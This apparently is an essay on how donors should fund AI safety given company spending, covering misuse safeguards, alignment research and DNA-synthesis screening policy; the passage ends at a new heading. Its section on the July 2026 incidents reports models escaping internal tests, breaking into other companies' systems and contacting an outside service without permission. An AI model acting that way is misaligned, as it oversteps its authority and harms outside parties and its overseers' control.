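AI companies sometimes support the same groups that donors fund. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May 2026 that vetted developers and government partners could use GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, to prepare for disease outbreaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI covers the cost of access, and SecureDNA is one of the users. Free access probably replaces little of SecureDNA's grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, since SecureDNA still has to pay its staff and run its screening service.

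Leading companies also cooperate against misuse through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to share safety information, and in February 2026 it published an update on how members were sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. One company's discovery can help protect the others' products, but a developer outside the forum may never hear about it.

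This activity fits the claim that companies pay to prevent misuse of their own services, but it does not show that they pay enough. The companies wrote the rating systems themselves and decide which safeguards each rating requires.

### The AI Safety Fund

Companies also pay for safety work outside their own walls. The AI Safety Fund, which they share with philanthropic donors, has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum announced the latest, worth more than $5 million, in December 2025, having chosen 11 projects from over 100 proposals. Their titles allow a rough sorting:

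| Subject | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Biological threats and dangerous biological abilities (4) | California Institute of Technology; Faculty AI; FutureHouse; SecureBio |
| Cyberattacks (3) | Morgan State University; Nemesys Insights; University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Hostile attacks on language models (1) | FAR.AI |
| Models that scheme against their overseers (1) | Apollo Research |
| Oversight and rules for groups of AI systems (2) | Institute for Decentralized AI; University of Toronto |

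Eight of the 11 projects deal mainly with misuse, though tests of dangerous abilities can also show what a misaligned system could do. The forum had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and this choice of subjects largely determined how many projects dealt with misuse.

These grants seem to support the industry-coverage argument, and one appeal to donors has used the fund in roughly that way. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, written soon after the launch, notes that the fund concentrates on simulated attacks and tests for dangerous abilities. It argues that companies largely neglect alignment theory, interpretability research on small models and adversarial robustness, and that independent donors should pay for them. Adversarial robustness means keeping a model safe when someone attacks it, which is a defence against misuse. The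 appeal therefore divides research by whether companies do it, and leaves some misuse work to donors.

The fund is also small, at roughly $10 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone took in that much revenue in under an hour and a half. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. A foundation that wants outside research on misuse cannot assume this fund will pay for it.

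### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has far more to give. This nonprofit owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it gave away only about $7.6 million, including $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

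The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, later wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected it to invest much more, at least $1 billion over the following year, in science and health, jobs, communities and what it calls AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience work, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants in four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The pandemic and cyber programmes mainly address misuse, while the work on model safety includes alignment.

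Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought success depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as one part of a larger problem. He acknowledged that AI companies invest substantial resources in model safety, by which he means making models truthful, reliable and aligned, but he still wants the foundation to pay for independent testing, public ways to check that models are safe in use, and further alignment research. So he does not treat company spending on a problem as reason enough for a donor not to fund it, even when the donor's money comes from the company.

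On cybersecurity, he does use a version of the coverage argument. Large companies can afford to protect their own systems, so he expects the foundation to put significant resources into important organisations that cannot. A donor who divided misuse work this way, by who can pay for it, could fund security for a small water company and leave a bank to pay for its own.

One of the resilience grants gives SecureBio $17.2 million to detect outbreaks faster. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* sets a target of getting a usable result three days after taking a sample, down from 14. SecureBio argues that the world will soon need defences that work regardless of any one company's safeguards. If it is right, others would still have to pay for work on a large part of the problem, even if OpenAI's safeguards were excellent.

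The foundation's other grants give a sense of its priorities. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, nearly as much as Zaremba's first round for all four kinds of resilience work. The foundation gave another $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Because its wealth depends on OpenAI's value, the foundation may be an unreliable funder of research or campaigns that would hurt the company's sales.

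### Misuse that company safeguards miss

Safeguards on a company's own service do not cover open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

These gaps suggest that safeguards on the leading services often only delay access to a dangerous ability. Suppose a company releases a model in January that could help with a certain kind of attack, and its safeguards block every such request. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears in May, the safeguards have delayed access by four months. That delay may be very valuable if hospitals and software companies use it to fix their weaknesses. If nobody does, most of the harm may just happen later.

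The lag between open-weight models and the best systems is only a rough guide. An open-weight model can match the best system from a few months earlier on average and still be much worse at one dangerous task, and the largest models need expensive computers. Safeguards also remain useful after open-weight models catch up with older systems, because the companies' newer systems may be more dangerous. But a shorter lag leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

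Developers that offer models over the internet also differ in how well they protect them against misuse, and an attacker can use whichever service is most permissive. For example, if five companies offered equally capable models, and four blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests while the fifth blocked half, the average would be about 89 per cent. But an attacker who went straight to the fifth company would have only half of their dangerous requests blocked, and improvements at the other four would make no difference to that attacker.

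Companies have the least commercial reason to make other developers' models safer. Anthropic can protect its reputation by stopping misuse of Claude, but it earns nothing directly by making a rival's model safer or a free one harder to abuse. Government testing may not fill the gap either. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that the voluntary US arrangements for testing powerful models before release exempt open-weight ones. Companies do sometimes pay for protection against attacks that need not involve their own products, as OpenAI does through its cyberdefence programme, perhaps because they expect the public to blame the whole industry. A donor still has good reason to look for gaps here.

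### What companies published on alignment before 2025

The best historical evidence on company alignment work is a 2024 review by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It covers 80 safety papers, found by searching the companies' websites and a large collection of preprints. The reviewers included a paper if it appeared on a company's site or if its first author worked at the company. They assigned each paper to the category that fitted it best, mostly from its title and abstract.

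Companies don't publish everything, so the researchers also considered why a company might want each kind of research. They asked whether it would improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful:

| Research area | Papers | Main commercial considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
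| Understanding models' internal workings | 19 | Attracts researchers and may lead to better models |
| Reliability in unusual situations and under attack | 10 | Allows use where mistakes are costly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or aims | 9 | Helps a company show regulators and the public that its models are safe |
| Preventing models from seeking power | 3 | May make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more dependable |
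| Safety by design | 2 | Pays off late, if at all |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Can also help with privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | May cause alarm or legal trouble |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Useful for AI agents, but responsibility for failures is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | Little publicity value, but might allow wider use of models |

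The counts probably understate how much the companies were doing about misuse, so they are weaker evidence against the industry-coverage argument than they first appear. Research on reliability, dangerous abilities and removing knowledge bears most directly on misuse, and it accounts for 21 papers. The other 59 are mostly about getting models to do what people want or understanding why they don't. But the review excluded safeguards for models already in use, such as monitoring customers. Companies also have good reason to keep research on attacks secret, because publishing it could help attackers.

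The analysis of incentives has lasted better than the counts. For example, it shows how liability, which should make companies more careful, can also discourage safety research. If a company builds a deceptive model to study deception and later sells a product that deceives someone, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew about the danger.

AI companies have strong reasons to develop safety tests, but also to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought that governments and philanthropists might usefully fund tests regardless of how much companies spend. The usual rule that money does most good where others spend least fails here, because donors are paying partly for tests that are independent of the companies.

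Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more research on control if outsiders first showed it was promising, and more on power-seeking once models displayed it. The prediction about control seems to have come true. In a 2026 interview, Geoffrey Irving, who has led safety research inside and outside the companies, described control as part of how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to watch their most capable models. Donors may be able to repeat this by paying for early work on a neglected method until it is good enough for companies to take over. They would then need to notice when the method was no longer neglected and move their money elsewhere.

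### When misalignment began to cost companies money

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from internal tests and broken into other companies' systems, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes. SecureBio notes that Meta made a similar disclosure. The testers had asked the models to hack, but not to attack real companies. Anthropic had also set up some of its tests wrongly, so people were partly to blame. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack by its models "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*.

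The consequences soon affected the companies' schedules. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of that month. In September, after an agent in training contacted an outside service without permission, it paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

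Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company also told investors it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. "Security" could refer to the theft of a model as well as to its behaviour, so misalignment is less clearly the reason for that delay than for OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

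Delays like these are expensive. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that it must release them continually to stay competitive, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports. Its revenue grew by 45 per cent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an increase of about $5.2 billion. If all of that growth came from new models, falling two weeks behind would cost about $800 million a quarter:

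$5.2 billion × 2 weeks ÷ 13 weeks = $0.8 billion

The true cost is probably lower, since existing customers also find new uses for old models. But even a quarter of it would exceed half of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. A company in this position has a clear financial reason to pay for research that would keep its agents within their instructions. Customers also want agents that stay within their instructions, because a business cannot safely give its files and passwords to an agent that ignores limits.

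The same figures give a company a reason to resume work as soon as it has dealt with the immediate problem, even if it does not understand the cause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy was to pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Thezvi reads the October filing as confirming that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause work that summer, so a company may still act without a binding pledge, but both paused only after their models had done harm.

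### Automated alignment research

Companies are also trying to use AI to do alignment research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine copies of its Claude model worked on an open-ended safety problem. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97 per cent of the performance gap the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. Anthropic published another study of automated alignment work in August.

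If results like this become common, the number of alignment researchers will be a worse measure of how much research is getting done. Companies would have an advantage over most nonprofits because they can use unreleased models and have far more computing power. A donor might then achieve more by funding access to computing power than by funding another salary.

The April result comes from one company's account of one task with a clear numerical score. Much of alignment work has no such score, especially work on whether a model is hiding something. AI could also speed up the development of more powerful models at least as much as it speeds up safety work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that there is too little data to tell which it speeds up more, and proposes measures such as how researchers divide their time.

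### Systems that outperform their supervisors

People who want donors to fund alignment can argue that even though companies now have reasons to fix agents that break rules, they will still underfund methods for systems far more capable than today's. Such work may be useless for the next product, and it may be too late to start once a failure makes its value obvious.

Irving makes this case for Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded with money from Coefficient Giving, in a June interview with Reed (2026) for 80,000 Hours' podcast. He thinks the leading companies all rely on a similar mixture of training models to have good character, using models to help supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but he worries that all the evidence for it comes from systems that are still worse than people in important ways, and that something may change once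 a model is better than its supervisors.

He gave an example from his time at DeepMind, where his team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems, because the good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task. The team could see the problem and correct it, but a highly capable system might do irreversible damage the first time its good behaviour fails to carry over. A failed attempt to make a model more capable is much less dangerous, because the developer ends up with a weak model and tries again.

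Resolution plans to study these problems with mathematics and small experiments that imitate what might go wrong in AI systems above human level. It might find that a certain obstacle defeats one family of training methods but not another, so companies would know which to abandon. Irving thinks companies have neglected theory because trial and error has worked so well for them. He also expects theory to be unusually easy to automate, since AI systems can search for counterexamples and check proofs.

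The companies partly agree that their present methods may not be enough. Anthropic has said it is "least certain about" whether alignment can be solved if AI systems fully take over their own development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. OpenAI wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems, and it said outside teams could pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

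OpenAI is therefore paying for some of the work that companies supposedly neglect, but its $7.5 million is less than 1 per cent of its $1 billion cyberdefence commitment. This comparison leaves out OpenAI's internal alignment research, and it exaggerates the difference if much of the cyberdefence commitment consists of free products. OpenAI also offers outside safety researchers a six-month fellowship with a stipend and access to its models (Waters, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*).

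Irving's case warrants caution. He was hiring for Resolution when he recorded the interview and had an interest in presenting its work as important and neglected. The July incidents were not yet public, so he could not consider how companies would respond to them. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, has disagreed with Irving since they worked together at OpenAI. Amodei thought that a model trained on enough good behaviour would continue to behave well as it grew more capable, but neither man can test this on systems that do not yet exist.

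Theory may also be neglected because it is hard. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once a leading supporter of work on the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents, moved away from it because it doubted that results would come in time. Governments can also provide money, and the UK government's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into a programme to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. A donor has to account for government spending as well as company spending before calling the field neglected.

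Irving applies the crowding-out argument to alignment when he advises researchers on where to work. He thinks that safety researchers at AI companies have reached diminishing returns, and that if one of them left, the company would probably make up for some of the lost work, so he wants many of them to join governments or nonprofits. This is a reason to choose independent research over company research, but not a reason to choose alignment over misuse. Irving also considers government tests for dangerous abilities important and thinks the UK AI Security Institute has already strengthened the companies' safeguards.

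### What the companies spend

Donors could judge the premise of the industry-coverage argument much better if companies published separate budgets for misuse safeguards and alignment, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done so. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express, though it warned that safety competes with product development for computing power, money and skilled staff. The argument therefore rests mainly on what outsiders can see, such as ratings, restricted releases, published papers and pauses, and this evidence favours work that a company wants people to notice.

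Anthropic reported that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and 12 per cent of the computing power used by AI systems doing research. The company did not divide either figure between misuse and alignment, and a single week may not be typical.

Still, the figure allows a rough estimate of spending on computing for alignment. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, much of it to serve customers. If half went to research and development, and the July week was typical, safety would have received about $270 million of computing in those six months. If half of the safety computing was for alignment, alignment would have received about $135 million, or $270 million a year, not counting salaries.

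80,000 Hours' figure of $1 billion a year for alignment and control leaves out company teams. Adding $270 million for just one company would make the field 27 per cent larger. If returns diminish logarithmically, an extra donated dollar would then do about a fifth less good than the published figure implies. Estimates of spending on misuse would likewise need to include computing for safeguards.

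## Biosecurity as the gap governments leave

An AI company's safeguards apply only to its own models. Someone who wants to start an outbreak still has to obtain genetic material, turn it into a working pathogen and expose people to it, and other organisations can interfere at each stage. Firms that make DNA to order can check what customers are ordering. Governments can test waste water for unfamiliar pathogens. Respirators and cleaner indoor air can keep people from breathing in a pathogen.

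These defences work whichever AI model the attacker uses, or if the attacker uses none. This supports a strong objection to the industry-coverage argument. A donor can accept that AI companies will pay to prevent misuse of their own products and still have good reason not to switch to alignment, because the companies gain very little from protecting the public against attackers who don't use those products.

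Suppose an outbreak-detection network costs $100 million a year and prevents $1 billion a year in expected damage worldwide. An AI company that would suffer a thousandth of the damage gains $1 million from the network, so it will not build one. A country that would suffer 5 per cent of the damage gains $50 million, which is still less than the cost. A donor who counts everyone's losses would value the network at ten times its cost.

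In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Gregory Lewis argues that standard economic theory predicts markets and political systems will both provide too little of anything that benefits the whole world and later generations. A state may also regard its own destruction as about as bad as human extinction, which gives it no extra reason to guard against the worst outbreaks. OpenAI and its foundation support some outbreak detection as a gift, but a donor cannot count on gifts to cover the whole problem.

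### What happens to a DNA order

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the most mature of these defences. Researchers buy DNA by sending a provider the sequence they want. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes how companies like his own screen these orders. The provider compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the planned use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

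The provider bears most of the cost of screening, which takes work, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a sale. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) points out that free open-source software has made screening much cheaper. Donors also pay for part of the system through grants such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's to SecureDNA.

The DNA industry is a useful comparison for anyone who expects AI companies to prevent misuse on their own. Many providers follow a screening protocol that their industry group wrote, as the industry-coverage argument would predict. Yet Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory. A provider that skips the checks may win the order, and one careless provider can undo the others' screening. In June 2026, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials made the same demand in GEN's *Open Letter*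 (2026).

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If eight in ten providers screened, and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a provider at random would fail about 72 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew which providers did not screen would always succeed, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which providers might let an order through.

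Even universal screening would have limits. Most systems check whether a sequence resembles known threats, and AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but keeps its dangerous function. Researchers have already used ordinary protein-design tools to produce variants of the poison ricin that got past industry-standard screening and that they predicted would still work. Scientists can also now assemble whole genomes from much shorter pieces of DNA than before. Monrad and colleagues conclude that screening gene-length orders alone is not enough. They are working on ways to check shorter pieces, and say they would prioritize screening less if it became too unreliable.

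### From voluntary guidance to the 2026 US policy

The US government first published screening guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). It revised the guidance in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI then led the White House science office to publish its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

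ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that anyone who received federal money for life sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from providers that followed the framework. The framework placed no binding duty on providers, manufacturers or customers outside federally funded research, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, so a privately funded laboratory could buy from any provider.

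On 5 May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on biological research that told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement arrived 15 months after the order's deadline, and in the meantime it was unclear what providers had to do. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the order as cancelling the earlier requirements. But in October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that a stricter standard from the old framework was still due to take effect on the 13th. It would require providers to catch sequences whose function makes them dangerous, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

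The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main changes:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same group, including organisations that receive the money indirectly |
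| Proof that a supplier screens | Mostly the supplier's own word | Certification, with tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Benchtop machines | Covered when a manufacturer sells one | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Screening systems report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI; suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |

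Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy still leaves out private buyers. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to bear the cost. A later president can also revise the policy, and NIST will do its part only if it has the money. More than a year earlier, ARI had asked Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded work in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). A Senate bill that Tom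 Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next session.

The 2025 order also produced a policy that has banned federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research since July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Such research can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The ban addresses accidents and reckless experiments more than deliberate attacks.

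### Rules in the UK and the EU

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways governments can promote screening: voluntary guidance, conditions on public research funding and procurement, and binding regulation. The UK has so far used guidance, the United States attaches conditions to funding, and the European Commission has proposed regulation.

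The government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers everyone who makes or uses synthetic DNA in the country. By August 2026, ministers were considering a law that could require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate and inform the authorities, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

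The UK's delay is hard to explain by the usual theory that a country will not pay for benefits that go mostly to foreigners. Franz and colleagues cite a UK analysis that put the security benefits of screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, found that compulsory screening would be worth its cost even if no other country adopted it. The science department had the centre present its analysis to officials, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). A government can therefore leave a gap even when closing it would serve its own citizens, perhaps because the costs are immediate and prevented attacks are invisible.

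The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require sellers of certain high-risk products and benchtop machines to screen and report, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The proposal, which the Council of the EU has published, describes national rules as inconsistent or absent. But the act mainly aims to make European biotechnology more competitive, so disputes over medicines or investment could also delay the screening rules. It was still a proposal in mid-2026, according to RAPS's *European Commission touts proposed Biotech Act in new staff report*.

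*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers outside the United States, especially in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening even without a treaty, because they want to keep access to the US market. This incentive would have little effect on suppliers with no American customers.

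### Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants

Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 as of its latest update. Its AI safety grants also roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. Biosecurity received a little under a fifth as much as AI safety in both years, so the funder did not shift money from one to the other. The 2026 figures are harder to compare because the biosecurity total covers only part of the year, while the expected AI safety total covers all of it.

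Early in 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for preventing and responding to engineered biological threats, with expressions of interest due by 11 May. It expected at the time to give more than $100 million to biosecurity that year, and has since passed that figure. Its *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* covers clean air and protective equipment, safeguards and governance for AI and biotechnology, policy and advocacy, and building up the field.

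Coefficient Giving issued the call mainly because it expected rapid progress in AI and biotechnology and wanted to "spend more and spend faster". It did not argue that governments were failing to pay, although governments could do much of the work it wanted to fund.

The dangers in the call also include misuse, possible misalignment and accidents. AI could help a hostile person make a new weapon, which is misuse. An AI system could use biotechnology to do harm, which may be misalignment. Well-meaning scientists could create mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which human immune defences might fail to recognise. That would be an accident and need not involve AI. A stockpile of respirators would help against a pathogen from any of these sources, so a donor who counted the whole biosecurity budget as misuse spending would overstate how much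 goes to misuse.

Some funding counted as AI spending can also reduce biological misuse. Coefficient Giving's AI grants include security and tests of dangerous abilities, while its call for biosecurity proposals covers safeguards on AI. A grant to test whether a chatbot helps with virology could come from either budget.

### How much AI adds to the danger

The case for spending AI safety money on biosecurity is stronger if AI makes biological attacks much easier. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do biological laboratory work. Among the 153 participants, 5.2 per cent of those with AI help (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it (about five).

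The trial had too few successes to rule out a meaningful effect in either direction. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, and a rise of 6 points would almost double the success rate. The trial is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it shows little about newer models or people who already have training.

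Richard Moulange, who worked on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thinks that the field has paid too much attention to beginners. In an interview with Wiblin (2026) for 80,000 Hours' podcast, he argued that AI gives the most help to people with real but incomplete skill, such as scientists with doctorates and moderately capable groups, because a beginner may fail however good the advice is and a well-run state programme may need no advice. Who benefits most also depends on how hard the task is. For something as hard as making mirror bacteria, perhaps only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to make the difference.

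Moulange cited Anthropic's studies of people with doctorates working on tasks relevant to weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped them little, Claude 4 Opus helped them noticeably, and with Claude 4.5 Opus they came close to a danger threshold the company had set in advance. He also cited the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. Experts correctly answered 22 per cent of questions in their own specialities, while the best AI model in early 2025 scored about 45 per cent. But Moulange accepted that such a test cannot measure manual skill, which may be one reason help from high-scoring models has not yet made novices successful in the laboratory.

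Even if AI helps each skilled attacker far more than each novice, novices could add more risk in total if enough of them try. For example, if AI raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent and a skilled group's from 10 to 30 per cent, the group's chance would rise 200 times as much. But if 500 novices tried for every skilled group, the novices would add more risk overall. Nobody has a reliable count of how many of either would try.

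If Moulange is right, the objection to relying on AI companies becomes stronger. He says that companies have set their safety thresholds largely around novices, partly because students are cheap and plentiful test subjects, so the thresholds may be poorly suited to the skilled attackers he fears most. These attackers can also use specialised biology models, most of which anyone can download. Safeguards built into open-weight language models may not last. The most promising kind is to train a model without dangerous data. He estimated that overcoming this would cost an attacker hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, and that the cost would fall to thousands within two years.

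DNA screening also becomes less reliable against highly capable individuals. Moulange's example is Bruce Ivins, the alleged sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, who worked at a leading US biodefence laboratory. A DNA provider that checked his employer and research purpose would probably have approved him. Moulange therefore puts most hope in defences that do not depend on identifying the attacker, such as wastewater monitoring, protective equipment, cleaner buildings and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

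Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent and expected the yearly risk to rise. Wiblin suggested that an AI trying to take over could make so many pathogens that no affordable defence would matter, a common doubt among people who worry mainly about misalignment. Moulange disagreed. If he is right, biosecurity also removes one way a misaligned system could defeat people, so donors concerned mainly with alignment have a reason to support it.

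### Whether government spending fills the gap

Governments spend far more on biosecurity than anyone spends on alignment, which is the obvious objection to the claim that they leave a gap in it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Lewis contrasted the roughly $3 billion that the US government alone had planned to spend on biosecurity in 2019 with the tens of millions spent on AI safety each year.

But much of the biosecurity money did not address the worst dangers. Lewis was concerned with catastrophes that might kill at least a tenth of humanity, and he thought existing programmes often overlooked risks of that size and the ways they were most likely to arise. 80,000 Hours therefore adjusted the total for relevance and guessed that relevant spending was about $1 billion a year. Even with this adjustment, biosecurity looked much less neglected than AI safety.

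The closest newer estimates are the two in 80,000 Hours' current guide: a broad count of pandemic spending, and a narrow one limited to the work that looks most effective against the worst outbreaks. The table takes the upper end of each. If the two problems were equal in scale and solvability, the choice of count would decide which deserved the next dollar:

| What the donor counts | Biosecurity | Alignment | Value of a biosecurity dollar relative to an alignment dollar |
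|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted estimate from about 2020, taking "tens of millions" for AI safety as $50M | $1B | $50M | 0.05 |
| Current broad count of pandemic work | $10B | $1B | 0.1 |
| Current narrow count of pandemic work | $100M | $1B | 10 |
| Narrow count for both, if a tenth of alignment work passes an equally strict test | $100M | $100M | 1 |

Alignment funding has grown about twentyfold since Lewis wrote, which explains part of the change since the first row. The much larger jump between the second and third rows comes entirely from deciding that 99 per cent of pandemic spending hardly counts. A donor who accepts that judgement could think that engineered pandemics are only a tenth as large a problem as misalignment and still value a dollar given to either cause equally.

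The narrow figure may already be too low. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants for 2026 exceed it by at least half, although some of that money will pay for several years of work and some may go to projects that 80,000 Hours would not count. If the most effective work received $200 million a year, the value in the third row would fall from 10 to 5.

Headcounts support the narrow view. A member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team counted about 160 people working full-time to reduce existential risks from biology, while 80,000 Hours puts the number of researchers on alignment and control at about 1,000. The biosecurity count excludes people who do this work as only part of their job, and the person who made it was trying to recruit people to the field. Still, the true number would have to be several times higher for the two fields to be equally crowded.

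The same staff member offered an explanation for why so few people work on the problem despite large budgets. Public health agencies have worried about pandemics for decades but tend to treat engineered ones as a low priority or outside their remit. Military biodefence has concentrated on weapons whose effects are mostly limited to the battlefield, so neither focuses on pathogens designed to spread through the whole population.

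This explanation does not imply that every kind of biosecurity is neglected. The staff member ranked vaccines and drugs below protective equipment, mainly because they take so long to develop and distribute, but also because pharmaceutical research already gets so much money. Moulange is keener on vaccines, several of which had reached the later stages of clinical trials. For a donor who wants to fill a gap that governments leave, the case for respirators is stronger, and the staff member thought private philanthropy might even afford a national stockpile for essential workers.

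Donors also have to adjust when governments act. Once the new US policy takes full effect, money spent persuading federally funded laboratories to use a screened supplier will mostly pay for something the law already requires. Orders from private buyers, very short pieces of DNA and benchtop machines will still need attention. The policy requires benchtop machines to refuse unauthorised jobs, but somebody has to make that protection hard to bypass. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines.

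## Policy and political advocacy as the gap

Some people who work on AI safety think the most neglected task is getting governments to act. They argue that researchers have already written plenty of good proposals, but donors pay too few people to turn those proposals into bills and press legislators to pass them. If they are right, a donor choosing between alignment research and misuse safeguards may be overlooking a better use of the money.

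### Researchers and advocates

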